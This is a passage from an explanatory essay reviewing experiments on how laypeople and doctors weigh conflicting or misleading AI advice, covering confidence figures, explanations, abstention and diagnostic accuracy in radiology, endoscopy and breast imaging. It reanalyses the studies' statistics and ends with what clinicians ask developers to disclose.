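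Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to hesitation and confusion over so much conflicting information. A duller explanation is that similar models split almost evenly on the hardest cases, where even the majority may be little better than a guess. The researchers didn't assign the splits at random, so the unanimous cases were probably easier too. (The remaining 88 participants received advice from three AIs with human names and faces, which made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.)

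The AIs in this experiment were equally accurate, which limits what it can show about choosing between them. Even a participant who knew every AI's record would have had no reason to favour any of them. The doctor with Tools A and B has the opposite problem, since her two tools disagree, so there is no majority, and one is much better tested than the other. She might consult three more tools to break the tie, but the extra tools may make the same errors, and people find unanimity persuasive even when it is wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba also point out that AI systems are easy to copy, so someone could create an artificial majority.

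### Several answers from one model

A chatbot can also contradict itself when a user repeats a question. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) found that inconsistent answers lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities but improved their understanding of the information, most of all when they read two passages. This seems a good result, because a model that contradicts itself deserves less trust, and the contradiction may prompt closer reading.

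*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) compared one answer from GPT-4 with ten answers to the same question. Each participant considered a single question throughout, such as who invented the lightbulb or whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust or workload, but with only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

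The interviews were more informative. Several participants took consistency as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another, who had seen a range of answers to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about." But one participant thought varied answers made the model seem more knowledgeable.

The logic puzzle shows how a user who goes with a model's most common answer can be wrong. The task is to work out which of three unrelated people has an elder brother. Keira has a brother and is the eldest child in her family. Clarissa, who also has a brother, and Olive, who has a sister, are the youngest in theirs. The answer is Clarissa. But in a set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother, although one of those eight reaches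 Clarissa by the end.

Current models would probably solve this puzzle every time, but they still give the same wrong answer repeatedly to some questions. Conflicting answers are therefore a stronger reason to doubt a chatbot than identical answers are to believe it.

### A trivia tournament with two AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a realistic test of choosing between conflicting AI answers. The researchers held two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Entrants in an open competition had built 16 AI agents for the tournaments, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Each team picked two agents as teammates, knowing them only by nickname, and had to work out from the results how good they were.

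On the relevant questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw both agents' answers, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and gave a final answer. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team guessed nitrogen. Magicarp also answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence, while RodeRunner answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The team kept nitrogen, which was correct.

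Over 1,440 decisions like this, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen agent 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6%, so the players were doing more than choosing which agent to copy.

A researcher watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for their choices. The published breakdown covers 682 decisions in which a team revised its answer and at least one of the three available answers was right. In 375 of these, the agents agreed and the team adopted their answer. The table shows the other 307, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

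| Main reason for the choice | Decisions | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team's own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| The agents' explanations | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50.0% |
| An agent's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| The agents' confidence figures | 11 | 54.5% |

Teams that chose by comparing confidence figures were right in 6 of 11 decisions (54.5%), little better than chance. The main text of the paper gives 52.3%, but the difference hardly matters with so few decisions, since 6 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 83%. The result fits the evidence that different systems' confidence figures aren't on one scale, but adds little to it. Experienced players rarely said they relied on the figures, which is perhaps more telling, although the figures may have influenced them without anyone mentioning it.

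When the agents agreed and the team adopted their answer, the final answer was right every time, largely because of how Gor and colleagues selected the 682 decisions. They left out every question on which the team and both agents were all wrong. Among the rest, adopting the agents' shared answer could be a mistake only if the team had been right to begin with. The 100% therefore means that no team gave up a right answer for a wrong one that both agents shared, not that two agreeing agents were always right.

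The paper also states that agreement on a wrong answer raised overreliance above 10%, which contradicts that result. Its detailed breakdown shows no overreliance when the agents agreed, and all 11 cases in which a team dropped a right answer for a wrong one occurred when the agents disagreed. The figure above 10% appears in a different row, which covers cases in which neither agent backed the team's right answer. Teams abandoned the right answer in 8 of those 62 cases.

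Teams were more likely to stay with a wrong answer when one agent repeated it and the other gave the right one. This situation arose in 31 decisions, and teams failed to switch in 20 of them, including 17 of the 21 where they had felt confident. In the other 967 decisions where a team was wrong and help was available, they failed to switch only 19 times. It is a little unfair to judge the teams by these 31 cases, because siding with the agent that agreed with them usually worked, even though it often hid a mistake they shared. When a team was right and at least one agent agreed, the team kept its answer in 601 of 604 cases.

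### Learning which agent to believe

When the agents disagreed, the share of decisions in which teams picked the right agent's answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% as the tournament went on. The starting figure can be below 50% because teams could also keep their own answer or give a new one. Over the whole tournament, teams without the right answer identified the right agent 83.3% of the time, so the lower figures presumably come from the hardest questions.

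Some of the improvement was probably due to experience. Teams saw which agents answered correctly during play, and their picks came to reflect the agents' actual performance, with a correlation of 0.76 in the in-person tournament. The correlation was weaker online, and each tournament had only eight agents. But the later rounds were knockout matches between the stronger teams, who also had a freer choice of agents, and the questions had a different theme each round. Any of these differences could have raised the figures without anyone learning to choose better.

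Players also reacted strongly to confident mistakes. In another part of the game, an agent could answer before its human teammates, and a wrong answer counted against the team. One question began with a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ, and a player immediately asked to mute the agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, although 73% of the decisions to mute came later than would have been best.

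Muted agents still gave answers in the rounds where teams had the final say. This was a good arrangement because an agent that is too quick to answer by itself may still have information its teammates lack. A hospital could likewise bar a tool from acting alone but still show its results to doctors.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that are right

In one game, a team faced nearly the same choice as the one between Tools A and B. The agent Magicarp agreed with the team's guess, with 95% confidence, while another agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, and one said the second agent's citation was more trustworthy because it came from the text of the question. On that evidence, the team switched to the second agent's answer, which was correct.

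This is only one episode, but it fits the finding that people judge an explanation better when they can check it immediately. The "citation" was a passage from the question in front of them. A reference to a medical journal would have taken longer to check and might not have existed.

Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the agent's answer was right and which agent a team would choose. The best predictors of a right answer were GPT-4o's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accurate), how much it cited specific clues (74%) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). Predicting "right" every time would have been about 59% accurate. The teams' choices were easier to predict from whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%), how similar it was in meaning to the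 question (66%) and how many words the two shared (63%), where chance was 50%. Citing specific clues was the only feature that ranked near the top for both predictions.

Teams therefore seem to have responded partly to the appearance of evidence. But the comparison may be unfair to them. GPT-4o could probably answer some of the questions itself, and it may have rated an explanation as coherent because the answer was right. Its ratings could then predict accuracy better than any judgment a player could have made from the explanation alone.

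The study is also observational. The agents produced their own confidence figures and explanations, so an agent with a good explanation may have had an easier question. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited clues, but the citations may not have been the cause.

### Choosing an adviser by its reasons

An AI system can also give good advice for bad reasons, or bad advice for good ones. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people to choose among three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. A questionnaire about values determined which option should suit each person. For someone who puts family first, one adviser would recommend keeping the time because being present matters, a second would recommend the same because it leaves room for a better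 job later, and a third would recommend the promotion because the money would help the family.

When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose in 40% of cases the one that used their own values to argue against the option that suited them. In 31% of cases they chose the adviser that matched both their values and that option, and in 29% the one that matched only the option. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative in terms they accept.

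The results support a weaker conclusion. Two of the three advisers always recommended the option that suited the participant, so anyone who preferred that option could vote for either. Together these two received 60% of the votes, compared with the 67% expected from random choice. The two advisers that argued from the participant's own values received 71%, compared with the same 67%. Participants may therefore have cared slightly about reasons, and they certainly didn't insist on a particular verdict, but neither effect is large. The questionnaire may also have misjudged which option some participants preferred.

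The preference disappeared when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks. The share of participants who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% when the adviser would only give advice to 38% when it would act on the participant's behalf.

These dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether choosing an adviser by its reasons leads to better decisions. In the trivia tournament it sometimes did, because players could compare the reasons with the question. A patient who finds a chatbot's reasons appealing has learned something about her own values, which matters when she is choosing between treatments, but their appeal isn't evidence about whether her growth is malignant.

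### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether people can tell a confident output from a well-supported one when the two conflict. Participants in the experiments on second opinions and panels saw no confidence figures. In the trivia tournament, confidence and evidence both varied, but the researchers controlled neither. There seems to be no published experiment that shows people conflicting AI outputs and varies stated confidence and evidence separately.

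The closest study is about human advisers rather than AI systems. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, Stanciu and Fiser (2022) had 60 people watch two advisers, both fictitious participants, guess 120 times which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. Each adviser marked how confident they were, and then the right answer appeared. The real participants then made 60 bets without seeing the pictures, using only the advisers' stated confidence and their answers, which always conflicted.

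In the main test, both advisers were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other was overconfident or underconfident by about 15 percentage points. The best strategy was to correct the miscalibrated adviser's confidence by that amount and then follow whichever adviser had the higher confidence. Participants didn't do this, even after 120 examples and regular summaries of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence. They still took some account of calibration, since greater confidence made an adviser more influential only if that adviser was well calibrated.

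Participants' confidence in their own bets depended only on the adviser they had sided with, not on how confident the other adviser was. This is a serious error. If two independent, well-calibrated advisers disagree, one 90% sure and the other 80% sure, the first has a 69% chance of being right (odds of 9 to 4). Someone who ignores the second adviser will still feel 90% sure.

Both advisers in that study had equally long records, so it says nothing about a source with few checked cases. An experiment on AI tools could fill the gap by keeping Tool B's 30% and its 2,000 cases fixed and giving Tool A one of four records. Each record would appear with a stated confidence of 95% for half the participants and 70% for the other half. With a base rate of 50% and independent errors, the correct combined probabilities would be:

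| Malignant growths among those given Tool A's figure | Correct probability of malignancy |
| --- | --- |
| 12 of 20 | 38% |
| 1,200 of 2,000 | 39% |
| 18 of 20 | 73% |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 79% |

The correct answer depends only on the record, so any difference between participants who saw 95% and those who saw 70% would show how much stated confidence alone influenced them. If participants gave similar answers for 12 of 20 and 18 of 20, they would be neglecting the record. The length of the record barely changes the first two answers, but it should affect how much people want to see more outcomes before they act, so the researchers would also need to offer to sell participants more information.

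A second version could vary which answer the evidence supports. Each tool would cite a finding or source that participants could open, and this evidence would support the more confident answer in half the cases and the less confident one in the rest. That would show whether the team that preferred an 80% answer with a good citation was typical.

The researchers should score each judgement against the correct probability, not the outcome. They would also need far more people than the 26 to 32 in each of Tsuchiya and Baba's groups. If each participant judged a single case, the researchers would need about 390 people per group to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who side with Tool A.

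## Experiments with doctors

Most participants in the experiments with several advisers had little expertise of their own. A doctor can usually read a scan herself, so she may disagree with even a single AI tool. How she weighs its output against her own reading suggests how she might handle two tools that disagree.

### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short description of the patient and diagnostic advice, which was right for six cases and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

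Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but the source label did not significantly affect anyone's diagnoses. Here too, people's opinion of a source poorly predicted how they used it.

After wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28% got both right, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. This implies that radiologists were right about 50% of the time and the other physicians about 38%. Some of these doctors may have been wrong even without the advice, since nobody in the experiment made a diagnosis without it for comparison. Wrong advice made an especially large difference in two cases where the abnormality was somewhere doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart. Advice that misses such an abnormality gives the doctor no reason to look there.

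### How radiologists combine an AI prediction with their own reading

Researchers need a doctor's readings both with and without AI to separate the AI's effect from the doctor's own errors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected both from 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had various chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray, and in some rounds they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's probabilities, or both. In one part of the experiment, each radiologist read the same patients with all four combinations of this information, at least two weeks apart.

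The cases came from 324 real patient records. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. Before starting, participants saw 50 examples of the AI's output and a summary of its accuracy, which is more than many doctors get with a new product.

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions made the radiologists' estimates more accurate when it gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range.

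Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists revise their estimates. It uses the same ingredients as the calculation for Tools A and B, but gives each source a weight:

log-odds with AI = 0.88 × log-odds from own reading + 0.26 × log of the AI output's likelihood ratio

Both weights are 1 for someone who combines the evidence correctly. The estimated weight of 0.26 on the AI's output means that radiologists gave it far too little influence. Suppose a radiologist concludes from her own reading that a condition is 50% likely, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of it. She should raise her estimate to 91%, but the model predicts that she will raise it only to about 65%.

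The AI sometimes did harm because radiologists made a second error, treating its output as independent of their own reading when both were based on the same X-ray. Underweighting the AI's output can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who adjusts her estimate too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the correct probability.

Suppose 20% of comparable patients have a condition, and the AI puts this patient's probability at 40%. On its own, that is evidence for the condition. But the radiologist has noticed a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 70%. If the AI usually gives more than 60% to patients who have both this kind of shadow and the condition, its 40% is a reason to lower her estimate. If she treats the two readings as independent, she will instead raise it to about 73%, using the weights above.

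To estimate how often this happens, Agarwal and colleagues compared what each AI output meant given the radiologist's reading with what it would have meant if the two were independent.

| AI output, if treated as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points the right way and isn't exaggerated | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Points the right way but seems stronger than it is | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
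| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The gains and losses almost exactly cancel when weighted by how common they are. This explains how radiologists could move their judgments towards those of a reader better than most of them and still not improve.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This is evidence against a rival explanation, that they fear being sued for missing something and so raise their estimates when the AI's figure is higher but never lower them. The weights are averages, and 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit, although Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 reanalysis in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more.

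The paper concludes that hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Hospitals would use the AI's figure to decide who reads each scan, but the radiologist would seldom see that figure. This conclusion assumes that radiologists keep making the same errors. The same analysis finds that many more cases should go to radiologists with AI if they learn to combine the evidence correctly. The paper uses expert opinion as the standard for correct readings, so it can't show whether patients would be better off.

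Tool B's 30% is the kind of middling figure that made these radiologists perform worse. The second error also matters for Tools A and B, because a doctor who overlooks the overlap between a tool's reading of a scan and her own may well overlook the overlap between two tools' readings of the same scan.

### Doctors who judged the AI's reliability for themselves

Endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, seem to have done better. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 of them to classify 504 growths from videos of real colonoscopies. They mainly had to decide whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous, and their answers were checked against laboratory analysis of the tissue. The doctors watched every video without AI advice and then, at least two weeks later,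 with it.

The AI system displayed no confidence figure, but its label could change from frame to frame and it sometimes gave no prediction, so doctors could treat a flickering label as a sign of doubt. When they rated the AI's confidence as very high, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 67% when they rated it as very low. When the AI contradicted their earlier diagnosis, doctors switched to its answer 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% of the time if it seemed very unsure. Their own confidence mattered less, with the switching rate varying only between 60% and 74% depending on how confident they were.

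The doctors' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. The AI's correct advice raised the odds of a correct diagnosis (odds ratio 3.48) more than its wrong advice lowered them (odds ratio 0.54).

Reverberi and colleagues conclude that doctors and AI together outperformed either alone. Whether they outperformed the AI depends on how one counts the videos in which doctors found its output uncertain or didn't notice it, about 14% of the total. The AI was right 72.9% of the time if those count as errors and 84.9% if they are left out, compared with 80.2% for doctors using the AI. A doctor could also have followed the much simpler rule of accepting every clear answer from the AI and using her own judgement for the rest. To match the 80.2%, she would have needed to be right on only about 52% of the remaining videos. So the doctors' case-by-case weighing was sensible, but may not have gained them much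 over this rule.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Reverberi and colleagues found that endoscopists gave the AI more weight when it was more reliable. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists gave it the correct weight, a much harder standard, and found that they did not. The endoscopists might have failed that test too. They also always worked without AI first, so practice may account for part of their improvement, although they received no feedback.

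The endoscopy study shows developers that doctors will look for signs of doubt in an output even if nobody designed any. These signs help only if the output is more likely to be wrong when they appear. A tool whose label stayed steady when it was wrong would have misled the same doctors.

### When an AI system withholds its answer

A developer can also withhold doubtful outputs, which is called abstention. This is safe only if doctors then decide as they would have without the AI. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, including physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

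The clinicians read case descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and the lung disease COPD, and some patients have more than one. Each clinician diagnosed three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a separate score for each condition, so it could withhold one score and still show the other two. Clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a missing score.

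The researchers chose which scores to withhold based on which ones were wrong. The 28 they picked out of 135 were right 10% of the time on average. The results below cover only those 28, so they don't show the AI's overall effect.

| Result for the 28 unreliable predictions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
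| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions recovered most of the lost accuracy, but changed which mistakes clinicians made. Compared with having no AI, overall accuracy hardly changed, but clinicians diagnosed fewer conditions that weren't there and missed more that were. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35%, a statistically significant increase.

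Jabbour and colleagues suggest three reasons why a missing score affects a diagnosis. Clinicians may think it means the AI found nothing, although everyone in this group had passed a check that they understood the message. The scores that remain visible may draw attention to those conditions and away from the missing one. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained, and may have switched to slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

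A doctor can also have good reason to treat a tool's abstention as evidence about the diagnosis. Suppose a tool abstains on 10% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. An abstention then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so a doctor who put the probability of pneumonia at 50% should lower it to 33%. But she needs the tool's record of abstentions to know this, and for another tool the ratio could be 2. In this experiment, an abstention was no reason to rule a condition out. Always giving the more common answer would have been right for about 54% of the withheld predictions, compared with 68% of all predictions, so the conditions in the withheld predictions were nearly as likely to be present as absent.

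Abstention would probably work less well in real use, because developers can't use the correct answers to pick out wrong predictions. The system would show some wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones. The clinicians always saw the three cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with no AI, but not the comparison between the two AI groups.

### Uncertainty scores on blood cells

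The gentler option is to show every prediction and mark the doubtful ones. Wang, Duell and colleagues tried this with five medical experts in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026). Each expert saw nine images of blood cells, each with an AI system's classification and an uncertainty score. Six of the nine classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses.

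Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that uncertainty scores are not enough to prevent overreliance. That is probably true, but this test can't show it, because nobody classified the cells without a score. With 30 responses, the true rate could also be from about 23% to 59%, and the range is even wider because only five people gave those responses.

Three of the six wrong classifications in the test had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who used the scores as intended would have accepted them. The experts then saw which parts of each image had contributed to the uncertainty. This generally lowered their confidence in wrong answers with high scores, but in four responses to wrong answers with low scores, confidence rose. In all four, the expert explained that the AI's sources of uncertainty matched their own, so shared doubts can make a tool seem sensible even when its answer is wrong.

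### Risk estimates that contradict the findings

A tool's figure can directly contradict evidence the doctor can see. For *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 15 invented breast-imaging cases to 20 radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, which described mammogram or ultrasound findings in text, without images. Two radiologists checked that the findings fitted the intended category of benign, intermediate or malignant.

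Each case had two versions with the same findings. One included an AI estimate of the risk of malignancy that agreed with the experts. The other included an estimate from a different risk band, such as a low risk for findings that indicated cancer, and an interpretation that matched that estimate. The two estimates for a case differed by 33 to 80 percentage points, with a median of 41. Each resident saw only one version of any case, so none had to choose between two AI outputs.

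| Residents and task | Estimate agreed with experts | Estimate contradicted experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early-stage, choosing what to do next | 77.3% right | 45.3% right |
| Advanced, choosing what to do next | 90.7% right | 89.3% right |
| Early-stage, categorising the findings | 57.3% right | 38.7% right |
| Advanced, categorising the findings | 88.0% right | 85.3% right |

The ten early-stage residents were in their first three years. When the findings indicated cancer, they chose the right next step in 92% of cases if the AI agreed with the experts and in 48% if it gave a misleading estimate. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were hardly affected.

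The two groups also differed in how much they trusted the misleading estimates. On a scale from one to five, the advanced residents' median confidence in the AI fell from five to one when its estimate was wrong, while the early-stage residents' fell only from four to three. The early-stage residents seem to have sensed a problem and often followed the AI anyway. They had reason to doubt themselves, because they categorised only 57% of the findings correctly even when the AI was right.

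Experience does not always protect doctors from bad AI advice. The cases were made to fit their categories, so a well-trained reader could tell from the text alone that the estimate was wrong, but real images are often ambiguous. In the endoscopy study, wrong advice harmed experts more than non-experts, perhaps because experts preferred a false alarm to a missed adenoma. Training helps most when a doctor can check the tool's answer against something she can assess more reliably than the tool can.

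### Failing to correct a faulty classifier

Doctors who can't check an answer may still learn from patients' outcomes that a tool is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Physicians saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had classified each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because both groups responded identically.

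In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the physicians' ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

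Their own treatment decisions helped to hide the error. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others, so about 19 of the first group would have recovered and 14 of the second. Counting recoveries alone would have made the classification look right. To test it, they needed to compare patients who had received the same treatment, but they had left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

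Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system. That conclusion is a little harsh for this first experiment. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the margin of error on the difference in recovery rates is about 28 percentage points, so the results couldn't rule out a moderate difference. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI had been tested, and if they assumed it had, they had some reason to keep believing it.

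In the second experiment, the physicians' error is harder to excuse. Another 118 physicians were given a drug that did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians left about 25 patients untreated, enough to see that most recovered anyway. They still rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, though the correct rating was zero. The AI's label can explain the gap between the two ratings, but not why both were so high. People often credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened without it, and an earlier study by the same researchers found similar results in the general public.

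Both experiments left out the medical knowledge that doctors normally use to question a classification. Neither had a comparison group that got the same labels from a human source, so they don't show that doctors defer to AI in particular. But the first experiment should worry a hospital that expects its doctors to notice a failing tool, because acting on the tool's output removed the evidence against it. Someone needs to compare outcomes across all the doctors who use the tool, including outcomes for patients for whom they ignored its advice.

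### Whether fewer overrides mean better decisions

Hospitals can easily count how often doctors override a tool. A framework for AI decision support published in 2025 cut override rates from 87.64% to 33.29%. Whether this improved decisions depends on how often the tool was right and which outputs doctors rejected.

Suppose every decision is a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer. If the tool is right 80% of the time, between 68% and 92% of decisions are wrong at an override rate of 87.64%, and between 13% and 53% are wrong at a rate of 33.29%. The drop in overrides must therefore have improved decisions. But if the tool is right only 40% of the time, the same drop changes the range from 28–52% wrong to 27–93% wrong, so decisions could easily have got worse.

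Override rates can also fall even if no doctor changes their mind. If doctors reject 50 of a tool's 100 outputs, and the developer then withholds 40 of those 50, the rate drops from 50% to 17%. The doctors' decisions stay the same unless the missing outputs affect them, as happened to the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

To find out whether overrides are a problem, a hospital has to measure separately how often doctors reject correct AI outputs and how often they accept incorrect ones.

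### From simulated cases to clinics

All of these experiments took place away from patients. The doctors couldn't order another test, ask a colleague or wait, which are often the best responses to a conflict. Nobody would be harmed by a wrong answer, so participants may have taken less care than usual, but they also had fewer interruptions. Agarwal and colleagues compared their participants with the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays in hospital, and found no discernible difference in accuracy. This suggests that the participants took reasonable care, but the original readings didn't involve the AI, so the comparison doesn't show whether doctors would respond to it the same way in hospital.

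The researchers also controlled how often the AI was wrong. Half the estimates in the breast-imaging study and two thirds of the classifications in the blood-cell study were misleading. If a real tool is wrong once in 50 cases, doctors will have far fewer chances to be misled, but they may stop checking its output. Experiments with so many errors can show that doctors follow bad advice, but not how many patients that would harm in a year.

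Small samples limit the finer comparisons most. The breast-imaging study had ten residents at each level of training, and its result for early-stage residents with malignant cases comes from 25 responses per version. A fall from 92% to 48% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study can't show which year of training makes the difference, or whether the difference comes from the training itself or from the kind of doctor who had reached that stage.

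Gaube and colleagues noted in 2021 that the few AI systems studied after hospitals adopted them had not improved patients' outcomes. A trial that compares screening with and without a tool, such as the Swedish trial of breast-screening software, can show whether the tool helps in practice. But it measures the combined effect of the software, the radiologists and the way they work together, so it can't show how a radiologist handled a conflict unless it records what she thought before she saw the score.

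A hospital could collect that information in routine care. The doctor would enter her own probability, see the tool's output, and then enter her final probability. The hospital would add the diagnosis later. With two tools, the hospital could show their outputs in random order and record her estimate after each. Some patients would have no confirmed diagnosis, because nobody biopsies a growth that the doctor and the tools all think is benign. The hospital would need to follow up a random sample of those patients, or its records would make agreement look more reliable than it is.

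## What doctors and patients ask to know, and what developers must tell them

A hospital that keeps its own records can tell its doctors how often a tool is right about their patients. Without such records, doctors depend on what developers disclose. Interviews suggest that doctors ask for much of the information they need, but disclosure rules entitle them to only some of it.

### What clinicians ask for

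At a public clinic in Singapore, an AI tool sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal before a radiologist reads them. Kuang, Fong and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors who had used it (*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, 2026). One doctor wanted to judge it like any other test: "what's the sensitivity, what's the specificity, what's the gold standard". Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays the tool flags, and specificity is the share of normal ones it clears. The gold standard, or reference standard, is whatever researchers used to decide which X-rays were really abnormal.

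A doctor also needs to know the base rate of abnormal X-rays, both in the test and in her own clinic. In an earlier test, the tool had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. It was right about 91.3% of the X-rays it called normal and 76.7% of those it called abnormal. These four figures imply that about half the X-rays in the test were abnormal. In a clinic where 20% are abnormal, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about 98% of the time when it called an X-ray normal, but only 45% of the time when it called one abnormal.

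The Singapore doctors complained that the tool flagged too much. Over ten weeks it flagged 410 of 587 X-rays, or 70%. At the error rates found in the test, about 64% of the X-rays would have to be abnormal for it to flag that many. Kuang and colleagues note that many chest X-rays in primary care show nothing important, so the tool may well have raised more false alarms in the clinic than in the test.

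Clinicians also want to know when a case is beyond a tool's competence. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium, who asked about error rates, reproducibility and whether the training data represented their patients. One radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." The physicians thought AI would be most valuable in ambiguous cases but trusted it least in those cases.

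Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, part of a report for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that draws on interviews with clinicians, explains why it is hard to tell where an AI tool stops being reliable. Doctors may know roughly how often a laboratory test misleads, and that rate stays fairly constant across broad groups of patients. But an AI tool's accuracy can depend on features of the data that nobody has identified, and it can fall sharply at the boundary of the tool's scope, which is known as brittleness. Health Education England therefore wants clinicians to decide how confident to be in the tool's output for each patient. It says they should question an output that contradicts other evidence, but also take it seriously, because the tool may have found a pattern they missed. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell a doctor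 which to do in a particular conflict. A warning that the patient differs from those the tool was tested on would help her more.

The report also puts the false positive rate of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer at 75%, a figure that can easily mislead. It means that about three quarters of men who test positive don't have cancer, but statisticians usually use "false positive rate" for the share of people without the disease who test positive. Anyone comparing two tools' false positive rates has to check that both developers define the term the same way.

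Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma: 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners and seven melanographers, who photograph and screen skin. All but four worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had experience with AI tools. One dermatologist wanted to know a tool's sensitivity, specificity and limitations, what data it was trained and tested on, and how the developer took and processed the images, and also wanted it validated on local patients.

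Another dermatologist said that if the AI called a lesion benign but the dermatologist still found it suspicious, they would remove it, as they would after a similar disagreement with a colleague. This is reasonable if removing a benign mole does little harm and missing a melanoma does a lot. But someone who always follows this rule will never let the AI prevent an unnecessary operation, one of the benefits other clinicians in the study hoped for.

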